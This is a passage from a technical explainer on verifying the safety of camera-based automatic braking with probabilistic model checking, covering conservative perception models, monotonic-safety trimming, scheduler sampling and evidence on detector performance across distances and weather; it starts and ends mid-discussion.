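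Cleaveland and colleagues used the last three detection outcomes in their *perception model*, the probabilistic stand-in for the detector. They recorded 180,500 images in 500 constant-speed approaches in the driving simulator CARLA, then estimated the detection probability for each 10-metre interval of distance and each pattern of those outcomes. With 20 intervals and eight patterns, they had 160 probabilities to estimate.

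The assessor then *composes* the perception and vehicle models, which means running them in a loop. The perception model produces a detection or a miss, the controller sets the braking, the vehicle model updates the distance and speed, and the new distance changes the next detection probability. Probabilistic model checking covers every possible sequence and adds up the probabilities of those that end in a collision.

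Cleaveland and colleagues also measured the collision rate directly in 300 simulated approaches that started at 160 metres and 20 m/s. Twenty ended in a crash, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 10%. For a car that crashes far less often, an assessor has to rely much more on the model, so errors in the estimated detection probabilities matter more.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

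The 2021 model treats its detection probabilities as exact, although they are estimated from a limited number of images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this uncertainty with an *interval Markov decision process*, a model with a finite number of states in which each transition probability can lie anywhere in a stated interval. It can also include non-deterministic choices, which are not assigned probabilities.

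Non-deterministic choices arise because a finite model groups distances and speeds into boxes. Suppose one box contains distances from 28 to 30 metres and speeds from 9 to 10 m/s. If the car does not brake, it will be between 18 and 21 metres from the obstacle one second later. That range overlaps two boxes, one from 18 to 20 metres and one from 20 to 22. The model does not determine which box the car will be in, so a safe analysis assumes the worse one. Ranking states by safety can remove many of these choices in advance.

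The 2025 method builds the model in five steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into intervals.
2. Count the detections and misses in each interval and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability, with both a lower and an upper limit.
3. Divide the total error allowance among the intervals.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the detections at all distances, and use it to widen each interval for the change in detection probability inside it.
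5. Compose the resulting perception model with the vehicle model and compute the lowest probability of safety over all allowed probabilities and choices.

The fourth step is necessary because the counts measure only an average. Suppose that the assessor of the slow car collects 1,000 independent images in each of four intervals, and that the true miss probability at distance d, in metres, is

1 / (1 + e^((47 − d)/15)).

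The table shows the expected number of misses. The total error allowance is 5%, so each of the four intervals gets 1.25%, split equally between its two limits.

| Distance | Misses in 1,000 images | Upper limit on the average miss rate | Change in the curve | Widened upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 107 | 13.4% | 6.4 points | 19.7% |
| 20–30 m | 189 | 22.2% | 10.2 points | 32.4% |
| 30–40 m | 312 | 35.0% | 14.2 points | 49.2% |
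| 40–50 m | 467 | 50.7% | 16.5 points | 67.2% |

If misses in different images are independent, the true collision probability is the product of the miss probabilities at 38, 28 and 18 metres, or 0.98%. Multiplying the three upper limits without widening gives 1.04%, just above the true value. With ten times as many images at the same miss rates, the product would fall to 0.74%, below the true value. More images only make the estimate of each interval's average miss rate more precise, but the car takes its images near the far end of each interval, where misses are more common. Multiplying the widened limits gives 3.1%, which is about three times the true value but remains conservative however many images the assessor adds.

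### What the theorem guarantees

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with a confidence that the user chooses, the calculated probability of safety does not exceed the true one.

The theorem assumes that the fitted logistic curve captures how much the detection probability changes within each interval. The curve is smooth, so it can miss a sudden change. For example, if the detector rejects every object below a certain size in pixels, the detection probability may drop sharply at one distance. The interval's average would include the drop, but the fitted curve might show only a gentle slope.

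The Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals also require independent images, but the 2021 recordings contain 361 images per approach. Randomly choosing one image per approach from each distance interval would leave 500 independent images in each.

The evaluation used an automatic braking system with two detectors, a synthetic one and the neural network YOLO11 in CARLA. The synthetic detector's true detection probabilities are known, so uncertainty about the detector cannot mask an error in the bound. YOLO11 tests whether the method can handle a real network, although on simulated images. The conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking*, appeared in September 2025.

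### Replacing the curve with monotonicity

If the detector never gets better as distance increases, the neighbouring intervals already limit the change within each interval, and most intervals do not need the logistic curve. Let m(d) be the miss probability at distance d, and assume that it never falls as d increases. Take any distance d in one interval and any distance e in the next interval farther out. Then

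m(d) ≤ m(e).

This is true for every e in the farther interval, so m(d) is at most the average miss probability there, which is at most that interval's upper confidence limit. The same argument with the next nearer interval gives a lower limit. If L and U are the lower and upper limits from the Clopper–Pearson intervals, numbered outwards from the car, then for every distance d in interval i

Lᵢ₋₁ ≤ m(d) ≤ Uᵢ₊₁.

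The confidence is still 95%, because the calculation uses only limits that already hold simultaneously. The spread of test distances within an interval also doesn't matter.

In the example, the upper limits for the three critical intervals become 22.2%, 35.0% and 50.7%, and the bound on the collision probability rises from 3.1% to 3.9%. The bound is slightly looser, but it would still hold if the detection probability dropped suddenly at some distance.

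The farthest interval has no farther neighbour to set its upper limit, so that limit would be 100%. Testers can avoid this by collecting images slightly beyond the distance at which the controller starts to brake, as with the 40–50 metre interval here. The nearest interval's lower limit is zero because it has no nearer neighbour, but this doesn't matter when more misses can only make the car less safe.

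The assumption is harder to justify if the model accounts for earlier misses. Suppose that at close range the detector misses easy obstacles 2% of the time and hard ones 82% of the time, as before, and that at long range these rates are 50% and 90%. Both kinds of obstacle are easier to detect at close range, but after three misses in a row, the chance of another miss is 66% at long range and 82% at close range. This is because three misses are fairly common at long range even for an easy obstacle, while at close range they almost certainly mean that the obstacle is hard. The neighbouring intervals would then give the wrong limits.

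### Choosing the width of the intervals

Wide intervals contain many images, so their averages are precise, but the detection probability changes a lot inside them. It changes less inside narrow intervals, but each contains few images, so the averages are less precise, and the error allowance has to cover more intervals. The table shows the bound on the slow car's collision probability when the assessor spreads the images evenly from 10 to 50 metres and uses the neighbouring intervals instead of the curve. The true probability is 0.98%.

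| Width of each interval | Bound with 4,000 images | Bound with 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 5 m | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 2 m | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 1 m | 6.2% | 2.1% |

With 4,000 images, the best of these widths is 5 metres. With 40,000, narrower intervals are only slightly better. The assessor should choose the width before seeing the results, or use separate data to choose it.

The intervals can have different widths. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to choose the regions that give the tightest bounds. It bounds the size of perception errors instead of the probability of a miss. In two case studies, its results were less conservative than those of earlier methods.

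Any of these bounds can fail if the car drives in conditions that differ from the tests. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, by Peper, Miao and colleagues, also uses interval Markov decision processes, but adapts the guarantee to those new conditions. They tested the method on a synthetic perception model and on a standard control problem in which a car must climb a hill.

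### From single encounters to years of driving

The number of accidents a car will have in a year depends on its collision probability per encounter, how often it meets hazards and how fast it is going. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model all of a car's driving as random movement among eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling above or below 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states, counting any deceleration of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard.

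In the first set of experiments, the car responds perfectly to every hazard that it detects immediately. With a fixed probability, it overlooks a hazard at first and detects it a little later, possibly too late to avoid an accident. The table shows the results after 9,100 hours of driving when late detection is possible in all four hazardous states.

| Probability of overlooking a hazard | Probability of a serious accident | Probability of a minor accident |
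|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 0.01% | About 0.012% |

The probability of an accident falls in proportion to the probability of overlooking a hazard. Popov and colleagues describe both settings as probably very optimistic for current perception systems. In their experiments, perception failures between intersections add more risk than failures at intersections when speeds are above 15 m/s, while the reverse is true at lower speeds. A developer could use this to decide where to improve the detector first.

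The absolute numbers are less reliable. At an average of 60 km/h, 9,100 hours is about 550,000 kilometres, so a 0.1% probability means one serious accident in about 550 million kilometres. Human drivers have fatal accidents about that rarely and cause injuries far more often, so this is a surprisingly good result for a car that overlooks one hazard in every thousand.

The result depends on how rarely a late detection leads to an accident in the model. In the recordings, a car driving at high speed between intersections met a new hazard about 171 times per hour. If the car spends half of its 9,100 hours driving like this, it meets about 776,000 such hazards and detects about 780 of them late. If the probability of a serious accident over the whole period is 0.1%, at most about one in 780,000 of these late detections leads to one. In the LiDAR tests, by contrast, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds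 led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. Those tests were much more demanding than ordinary braking, but a difference this large shows how much the result depends on this rate. Popov and colleagues say that such accident rates may be impossible to measure accurately, so they vary them across plausible ranges.

The same problem affects their comparison of perception with the *driving policy*, the part of the car that decides how to respond. When they assumed perfect perception and gave the driving policy a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident rose to 1.2%. When both could fail, the result depended almost entirely on the failure rate of the driving policy after a timely detection. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. But the perception setting is a probability per hazard, while the driving policy setting is a rate over time, so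 the same number does not represent the same reliability for both. In the combined experiments, the car also overlooked at most 1 hazard in 10,000. A detector that overlooked 1 in 100 would add a hundred times as much risk from late detections, and perception could then matter much more.

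## Simplifying the collision model with monotonic safety

A collision model that leaves many choices open can take a long time to analyse, because a conservative analysis has to find the worst combination. *Monotonic safety* is the assumption that the car is at least as safe when it is farther from the obstacle or driving more slowly. The 2021 braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues uses this assumption to remove most of the choices before the analysis. This made the analysis about ten times faster for the braking car and up to a hundred times faster for a system of water tanks. The assumption does not reduce the number of labelled images needed to measure the detector.

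### Where the open choices come from

The open, or non-deterministic, choices arise because a finite model groups distances and speeds into cells. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard rule for connecting them, which is to include a transition from one cell to another if at least one point in the first leads to a point in the second. The model then contains everything the real car could do, and usually some behavior that is impossible for the car.

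The cell in the earlier example covers distances from 28 to 30 metres and speeds from 9 to 10 m/s. If the car now brakes at 2.5 m/s², one second later it will be 18 to 21 metres from the obstacle and moving at 6.5 to 7.5 m/s. If cells are 2 metres and 1 m/s wide, this range overlaps four of them. The table gives an invented probability of staying safe starting from each one.

| Speed after one second | 18–20 m from the obstacle | 20–22 m from the obstacle |
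|---|---|---|
| 7–8 m/s | 90% | 96% |
| 6–7 m/s | 97% | 99% |

A safe analysis uses 90%, because most cars will go on to the 90% cell if they tend to enter the first cell near its closest and fastest corner. Giving the four cells equal probabilities would produce an average of 95.5%, but nothing justifies those probabilities.

### Searching for the worst scheduler

A *scheduler* is a rule that settles every open choice in the model. Once it fixes the successor of each cell, only the detector's behaviour is random, so the model has a single probability of staying safe. The analysis needs the worst scheduler, which is the one that makes this probability lowest.

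The number of schedulers grows quickly. Ten cells with four possible successors each allow 4¹⁰ schedulers, or about a million. In the 2021 study, even a tiny model, with a car starting 9 metres from the obstacle at 1.2 m/s, had 11,664 schedulers.

A model checker does not have to try them one by one. It can work backwards from the cells where the car has stopped or come too close, and calculate the lowest safety probability of each earlier cell from those of its successors. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle from the first cell 80% of the time. After a detection, the car brakes and the worst successor has a safety probability of 90%. After a miss, it does not brake, and the worst successor has, say, 60%. The safety probability of the first cell is then

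0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

This calculation is still slow if the car can reach many cells. After two seconds of braking at 2.5 m/s², the car in the example could be in any of nine cells, and each needs its own calculation. The number of cells keeps growing, and the calculation also has to cover different sequences of detections and misses.

The cells also make the result more pessimistic than the real car's behaviour. A real car that starts at 9 to 10 m/s slows to between 4 and 5 m/s after those two seconds. In the model, the worst path goes from 9–10 to 7–8 and then to 5–6 m/s, because the model allows the car to be anywhere in its current cell at every step. Smaller cells reduce this error but increase the number of cells to analyse.

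### Ranking the states

Monotonic safety ranks states in the same way that the monotonicity assumption ranks test conditions. Cleaveland and colleagues use three orderings in the 2021 study:

- **Distance:** moving the car farther from the obstacle does not reduce its probability of staying safe.
- **Speed:** slowing the car down does not reduce its probability of staying safe.
- **Water level:** moving the level in any tank towards the middle does not reduce the probability of staying safe.

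The third ordering applies to the study's other example, in which a controller relies on error-prone level readings to keep tanks from overflowing or running empty. In a tank that holds 100 units, a level of 80 ranks as harder than 60, and 20 ranks as harder than 40. Levels of 20 and 80 are not ranked against each other, because the tank is closer to running empty at 20 and closer to overflowing at 80.

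Engineers who know the system have to supply these orderings. They can find candidates by asking which states have a larger margin before they break the safety rule, which gives the distance and water-level orderings. If greater distance makes the car safer, lower speed should too, because a faster car loses more distance in each time step. An analyst can combine several orderings as long as they do not contradict each other.

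The formal definition has to mention schedulers, because a state has no single safety probability until a scheduler has settled the open choices. Write a ≽ b if state a is at least as hard as state b, and S(a, σ) for the probability of staying safe from state a under scheduler σ. For probabilistic model checking, the assumption is

if a ≽ b, then S(a, σ) ≤ S(b, σ) for every worst scheduler σ.

A second version applies to *scheduler sampling*, a method that tries out randomly chosen schedulers:

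if a ≽ b, then S(a, σ) ≤ S(b, σ) for every scheduler σ.

The second version is much more demanding. A scheduler can settle the open choices favourably for a car that starts at 20 metres and unfavourably for one that starts at 22 metres. The closer car may then be safer, which violates the second version but violates the first only if the scheduler is also one of the worst.

### Trimming the successors

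*Trimming* deletes successors that the ordering ranks as safer than another successor of the same cell. In the example with four successors, the 90% cell, at 18–20 metres and 7–8 m/s, is both the closest and the fastest. It is therefore the least safe, and trimming deletes the other three. After two seconds of braking, the trimmed model has one cell to analyse instead of nine. Trimming leaves the detection probabilities unchanged.

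An analyst who trusts only the distance ordering can delete fewer cells. They can still delete the two cells at 20–22 metres, because each has a closer cell with the same speed. They keep both cells at 18–20 metres, because distance alone does not rank them.

Scheduler sampling needs a stricter rule. The analyst may trim a cell's successors only if the ordering ranks one of them as at least as unsafe as all the others, and then keeps only that one. With the distance ordering alone, no successor in the example qualifies, so all four stay. Deleting only some of them could make the result less conservative, because the sampler would choose each remaining successor more often. Suppose a cell has three successors, A, B and C, and the ordering ranks A as safer than B but does not rank C. Deleting A raises the chance of choosing C from one in three to one in two, and C may be the safest of the three.

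### Why trimming preserves the worst case

The proof for model checking changes a single choice in a worst scheduler. Suppose that this scheduler moves the car from cell s to a successor that trimming deletes. Change only that choice, so that the car moves to a harder successor that remains. The probability of staying safe has two parts:

P(safe) = P(safe and never in s) + P(reaches s) × P(safe from s).

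The change affects neither the first part nor the probability of reaching s. It cannot increase the probability of staying safe after reaching s, because staying safe is at least as hard from the new successor as from the old one. The changed scheduler is therefore also a worst scheduler, and the trimmed model still contains it. If the ordering is correct, trimming does not change the lowest safety probability.

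The proof requires that the model has no infinite paths, so that the car can never return to s after leaving it. Without this condition, trimming can greatly overstate the system's safety. Suppose cell A has two successors, B and C. The system fails half of the time from B and otherwise ends safely, while from C it always returns to A. The worst scheduler moves from A to B, so the safety probability is 50% from both B and C, since C leads back to A and then to B. Because of this tie, the definition allows an analyst to rank C as at least as hard as B and delete B. The system then moves between A and C forever without failing, and its calculated safety probability rises from 50% to 100%.

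The braking car meets the condition in principle because it never speeds up, so it either stops or reaches the obstacle. Coarse cells can still introduce a loop. A car moving at less than 1 m/s may be in the same 2-metre cell a second later, and in the model it could then stay there indefinitely. Adding a count of elapsed time steps to the state removes such loops but increases the number of states.

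If the ordering is wrong for some cells, trimming may delete the worst successor. Deleting choices can never lower the minimum, so any such error makes the car look safer than it does in the full model. Cleaveland and colleagues found errors of this kind in models small enough to check completely, and constructed counterexamples to all three orderings.

### Model-checking results

Cleaveland and colleagues first analysed the braking car approaching from 160 metres at 20 m/s, using cells of different sizes. The measured safety probability from this starting point was 93.3% over 300 simulated runs. The trimmed model was faster than the untrimmed one, and its safety probability was below the measured value for a range of cell sizes. The researchers then fixed the cell size and varied the starting distance and speed. The two models gave similar safety probabilities, but the untrimmed one took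 about ten times as long.

The time savings were larger for the water tanks. Several untrimmed models took more than an hour to analyse. Trimming reduced the analysis time by up to a factor of 100, and the safety probabilities were again similar. A likely reason for the larger savings is that the number of open choices multiplies across tanks. If the level in each tank has two possible successors, two tanks have four combined successors and five tanks have 32.

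To check the orderings, Cleaveland and colleagues reversed them, so that trimming kept the successors ranked as safest. The calculated safety probabilities became very high for both systems, as they should if the original orderings are mostly right. This test would expose an ordering that was generally backwards but could easily miss one that was wrong for only a few cells.

### Sampling schedulers

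Some models are too large for exhaustive analysis even after trimming. Statistical model checking instead simulates runs of the model and counts how many stay safe. Cleaveland's doctoral thesis, *Scalable and Risk-Aware Verification of Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024), notes that such methods scale better but give weaker guarantees, which may not be conservative.

A simulation cannot start until something settles the open choices. Choosing successors at random would give an average over the possible choices, not the worst case. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, instead pick whole schedulers at random and test each one separately:

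1. Draw a random number that identifies one scheduler.
2. Simulate an approach. At every open choice, combine the scheduler's number with the sequence of states so far, and use the result as the seed of a random number generator that picks the successor.
3. Use a separate generator for the detections and misses.
4. Simulate many approaches with the same scheduler and record the share that stay safe.
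5. Repeat the process for other schedulers and keep the lowest share.

The same scheduler number and the same history always produce the same seed, so a scheduler makes the same choice whenever the same history recurs. The computer does not have to store a table of choices, which could be as large as the model. Legay and colleagues tried a refined version of the method on a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, in which six tourists look for a meeting place. The method estimated the minimum probabilities of meeting within 20 and 25 steps as 0.496 and 0.745, close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.75, within a few tens of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

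Scheduler sampling can go wrong in two opposite ways. Every estimate contains some random error, and the lowest of many estimates is likely to be one whose error happened to be downwards. With enough schedulers, the result can fall towards zero whatever the true values are. Legay and colleagues prevent this by running more simulations for each scheduler. If M is the number of schedulers, and all estimates must lie within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, each scheduler needs

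N = ln(2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M))) / (2ε²)

simulated runs. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 80% confidence, one scheduler needs 461 runs. Ten schedulers need 902 runs each.

The sampler can also miss the worst schedulers, which makes the system look too safe, and running each sampled scheduler more times does not help. According to *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the effort needed to find a nearly worst scheduler depends on what share of all schedulers are nearly as bad. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017) adds that model size otherwise has little effect. If the worst case requires choosing the least safe of four successors in each of ten cells, only about one scheduler in a million does so, and the analyst would have to sample about three million schedulers for a 95% chance of drawing one. Legay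 and colleagues' confidence level covers only the estimates for the schedulers they drew, and they describe confidence in having found the true worst case as an open problem.

### What trimming does for the sampler

Trimming removes many of the favourable schedulers, so the sampler is more likely to draw a bad one. Cleaveland and colleagues prove this by comparing schedulers of the trimmed and original models. If trimming cuts one cell's successors from four to one, each scheduler of the trimmed model corresponds to four in the original that differ only in their choice at that cell. Under the second version of monotonic safety, the trimmed scheduler is no safer than any of the four.

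Suppose we draw ten schedulers at random from the original model and replace each with its trimmed counterpart. Each trimmed scheduler is the counterpart of exactly four original ones, so the ten replacements are also a fair random sample from the trimmed model. No replacement is safer than the scheduler it replaced, so the lowest safety probability among the ten cannot rise. For any threshold, the lowest probability in the trimmed sample is therefore at least as likely as the lowest in the original sample to fall at or below it. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. The proof assumes that the analyst knows each scheduler's safety probability exactly and, like the first proof, that the model has no infinite paths.

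This guarantee is weaker than the one for model checking. Sampling the trimmed model gives results no higher than sampling the untrimmed model with the same number of schedulers, but they can still be higher than the true worst case. The sampler is certain to draw the worst scheduler only if trimming leaves a single one, and even then its estimate contains random error.

### Sampling results

Cleaveland and colleagues estimated each scheduler's safety probability to within 5 percentage points with 80% confidence. They repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the estimated safety probability, with the running time in brackets.

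| Starting point | Untrimmed, 10 schedulers | Trimmed, 10 schedulers | Trimmed, 1 scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m, 14 m/s | 0.991 (171 s) | 0.919 (201 s) | 0.962 (15 s) |
| 130 m, 18 m/s | 0.962 (603 s) | 0.802 (179 s) | 0.831 (11 s) |
| 160 m, 14 m/s | 0.993 (203 s) | 0.919 (250 s) | 0.943 (17 s) |
| 160 m, 18 m/s | 0.966 (608 s) | 0.802 (228 s) | 0.846 (12 s) |

At every starting point, a single scheduler from the trimmed model gave a lower safety estimate than the lowest of ten from the untrimmed model. From 160 metres at 18 m/s, for example, the estimated collision probability rose from 3.4% to 15.4%, and the running time fell from about ten minutes to 12 seconds. The comparison is fair to the untrimmed model, because taking the lowest of ten noisy estimates tends to reduce its safety estimate.

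That tendency makes it harder to interpret the difference between using ten trimmed schedulers and using one. If each estimate came from 461 runs and the true safety probability were 0.846, random error alone would put the lowest of ten estimates about 2.6 percentage points below that value on average. The observed drop was 4.4 points, so more than half of it could be noise.

A lower safety estimate is not necessarily more accurate, either. The study has no CARLA braking runs at 18 m/s, but 6.7% of its runs at 20 m/s ended in a crash. If a slower car is at least as safe, the trimmed estimate of 15.4% is probably more than twice the real collision probability at 18 m/s. It errs on the side of caution, while the untrimmed estimate of 3.4% could be too low.

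Errors of up to 5 percentage points are acceptable for this car, which crashes in several per cent of its approaches, but they are far too large to support a claim that a car collides in fewer than 1 of 10,000 encounters. By the zero-failure rule, supporting that claim for even one scheduler would take about 30,000 simulated runs without a collision.

### What "less data" means

The 2021 study describes its method as data-efficient, meaning that it needs fewer simulated runs of the finished model. If each scheduler needs 461 runs, using one scheduler instead of ten reduces the total from 4,610 to 461. In these runs, a computer draws detections and misses from the perception model's probabilities, without using a camera image or a neural network.

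Trimming does not reduce the amount of data needed for the perception model. The trimmed and untrimmed models use the same detection probabilities, which Cleaveland and colleagues estimated from all 180,500 labelled images. Trimming therefore saves very little for an assessor whose main expense is recording and labelling real encounters. It helps most when the images already exist and the assessor wants to compare many starting points, controllers or cell sizes.

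Trimming also cannot correct errors in those detection probabilities. The first proof shows that the trimmed and untrimmed models have the same worst case, so if the perception model is too optimistic, both results will be too. In their 2025 paper on conservative perception models, Cleaveland and colleagues tested the effect of treating observed detection rates as exact. They simulated 500 braking approaches in CARLA from 50 metres at 20 m/s, a start so close that 330 ended in a crash. The safety range calculated from the exact rates never contained the measured value, whatever the width of the distance intervals, while the ranges from their own method, which widens the detection probabilities, always did.

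The 2025 method keeps every successor cell, so its guarantee does not depend on monotonic safety, but it loses the speed-up from trimming. It used about 181,000 labelled images, almost the same number as in 2021.

Retraining the detector can invalidate the trimming as well as the detection probabilities, because whether a car is safer at 22 metres than at 20 depends partly on how well the detector works at each distance. After retraining, an assessor therefore needs new labelled images and has to justify the distance and speed orderings again before reusing the trimmed model.

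## Checking whether monotonicity holds

To apply test results from hard conditions to easy ones, an assessor has to show that the whole car is at least as safe in the easy ones. Most published evidence concerns only the detector, but the detector's performance and the car's safety can each get worse without the other doing so.

Road grip is a simple example. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, needs 25.84 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt. If the detector always finds a stop sign at 40 metres, the car stops in time on the dry road but not on the wet one, even though the detector works equally well on both. If fog on the dry road reduces the detection distance from 60 metres to 40, the detector performs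 worse, but the car still stops in time.

### When closer or faster is safer

Cleaveland and colleagues built small examples in which each of their orderings fails. Their simplified car takes one image per second and has no filter, and it counts as safe if it stops anywhere before the obstacle.

In the distance example, the car drives at 11 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s² after a detection. At a distance of d metres, it detects the obstacle with probability 1 − d/20, so detection becomes steadily more likely as the car gets closer.

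- **Starting at 13 metres:** The car detects the obstacle with probability 35%. If it misses, it collides. If it brakes, it is 2 metres away one second later and still moving at 1 m/s, so it needs another detection, which has a probability of 90%. Its chance of staying safe is 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315.
- **Starting at 14 metres:** The first detection has a probability of only 30%. If the car brakes, it is 3 metres away one second later and has two chances to make the second detection, with probabilities of 85% and 90%. Its chance of staying safe is 0.30 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.10) = 0.2955.

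The extra metre gives the car more room at the end, but this doesn't make up for the lower chance of detecting the obstacle at the start. The distance ordering can therefore fail even though the detector behaves exactly as engineers expect. With a flatter detection curve, 1 − d/40, the farther car is slightly safer again, at 0.648 compared with 0.641.

The reversal also depends on the long gap between images. If a car starts 11 metres farther back, at 24 metres, and misses the obstacle, one second later it is at 13 metres, in the same state as a car that started there. Starting a whole step farther back is therefore never less safe, provided that early braking does no harm and detections do not depend on earlier images. This argument does not cover starting only part of a step farther back. However, at this speed a car that takes 20 images per second moves only 0.55 metres between them, and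 the detection probability usually changes little over that distance, so any reversals should be much smaller.

In the speed example, the detector finds the obstacle half the time at every distance. The controller brakes at 3 m/s² when the obstacle is more than 11 metres away and at 10 m/s² when it is closer. Both cars start 20 metres from the obstacle.

- **Starting at 9 m/s:** The car is 11 metres away after one second, where strong braking is available. A detection there stops it in time whether or not it detected the obstacle at 20 metres, and a miss leads to a collision. Its chance of staying safe is 0.5.
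- **Starting at 8 m/s:** The car is 12 metres away after one second, where it can still only brake lightly. If it missed the obstacle at 20 metres, it can no longer stop in time. If it detected the obstacle, it has slowed to 5 m/s, and its chance of stopping is 87.5% after a detection at 12 metres and 50% after a miss. Its chance of staying safe is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.344.

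The published proof swaps the labels of the two speeds, but its conclusion is correct. The faster car is safer because it reaches the strong-braking zone one image earlier. Distance has no effect on this detector, so the reversal comes entirely from the controller.

The water-tank ordering fails even more easily. A tank that holds 100 units loses 3 units per step, and each refill adds 40. The sensor gives random readings, which trigger a refill 40% of the time. Over four steps, a tank that starts at 10 stays safe with probability 0.69. One that starts at 40, much closer to the middle, stays safe with probability only 0.48, because two refills are enough to make it overflow.

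### How often the orderings fail

Cleaveland and colleagues also built models small enough to check under every scheduler. For each pair of states that trimming had used, they calculated the share of schedulers under which the ordering was correct.

| | Braking car | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of states checked | 17 | 5 |
| Pairs ordered correctly under every scheduler | 15 | 2 |
| Lowest share of schedulers for any pair | 50% | 81% |
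| Lowest safety probability, full model | 0.986 | 0.261 |
| Lowest safety probability, trimmed model | 0.990 | 0.303 |

For the braking car, one of the two remaining pairs was in the right order under 50% of schedulers and the other under 65.6%. Cleaveland and colleagues think both pairs probably lie near boundaries where the controller changes its braking. Two bad pairs out of 17 were enough to make the result unsafe, because trimming reduced the calculated failure probability from 1.4% to 1.0%, more than a quarter below the true figure.

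In the larger braking models, by contrast, the trimmed safety probability stayed below the measured one, and Cleaveland and colleagues conclude that the method remains conservative in practice even when the orderings sometimes fail. This result is weak evidence that the orderings are right. The 300 simulated runs left the collision probability uncertain by several percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect an error of 0.4 points. Grouping states into cells also makes the estimate pessimistic, which may have hidden errors in the ordering.

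An assessor can check more directly whether trimming does harm by analysing both the full and the trimmed model from a few important starting points. If the ordering is correct, both models give the same lowest safety probability, so any difference means the ordering is violated. Equal results don't prove the ordering in general, but they show that trimming did no harm from those starting points. The full model takes longer to analyse, but the assessor needs it only for this check.

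### Detectors in harder conditions

Detectors usually become less accurate as image quality falls. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four detectors lost accuracy steadily as most kinds of artificial image corruption became more severe. Hiding part of an object has a similar effect. The detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. The largely hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average, at 16.9 metres compared with 13.2, so distance may explain part of the difference.

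A decline can be monotonic without being gradual. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested models that detect camouflaged objects at five levels of image corruption. Two of the models lost much of their accuracy between blur levels 3 and 4. A fitted logistic curve can miss this kind of sudden drop.

Weather conditions are harder to rank. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. The table shows the average precision of one of them, YOLO11m. Average precision runs from 0 to 1, and both missed objects and false alarms lower it.

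| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Buses | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Trucks | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Night was the worst condition for every kind of object and for all five detectors. The average score was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, but only because the scores for buses and trucks were higher. The detector found 55% of people in clear weather, 45% in fog and 36% at night. Snow was easier than rain for cars and people but harder for buses and trucks, so no single ranking of rain and snow fits all four kinds of object.

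The apparent benefit of fog may not be real. The clear images came from one dataset and the others from a second, and the fog images contained only 23 buses. The score for buses rose from 0.62 to 0.69 in fog, but Mahin and colleagues report every improvement as a drop of 0%, so their table of losses shows no change. An assessor looking for reversals has to check the original scores.

Other studies found reversals within a single set of tests. *PaniCar* (2025) measured how confidently a detector called Faster R-CNN recognised a car with flashing emergency lights. Its confidence peaked at 10 metres and was lower farther away and at closer range, where the lights saturated much of the image. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested methods for recognising unfamiliar images, a different task from detecting obstacles. One method improved on some kinds of unfamiliar image at the two highest of five noise levels.

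Broad weather labels can also fail to capture what makes an image difficult. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes an algorithm that sorted driving images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality. It classed YOLOv5 as unreliable in a group of daytime images of overcast city streets but reliable in a group of daytime images of snowy ones. An assessor who ranked snow as harder than cloud would have put these two groups in the wrong order.

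### Tests of whole cars

Track tests of production cars measure the combined effect of detector, controller and brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, drove three cars at 25 miles per hour towards a pedestrian dummy crossing a dark road. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much each car slowed at different light levels, in lux. The table shows the low-beam results for two of the cars.

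| Car and clothing | No road lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V, white | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5, white | 38% | 33% | 32% |

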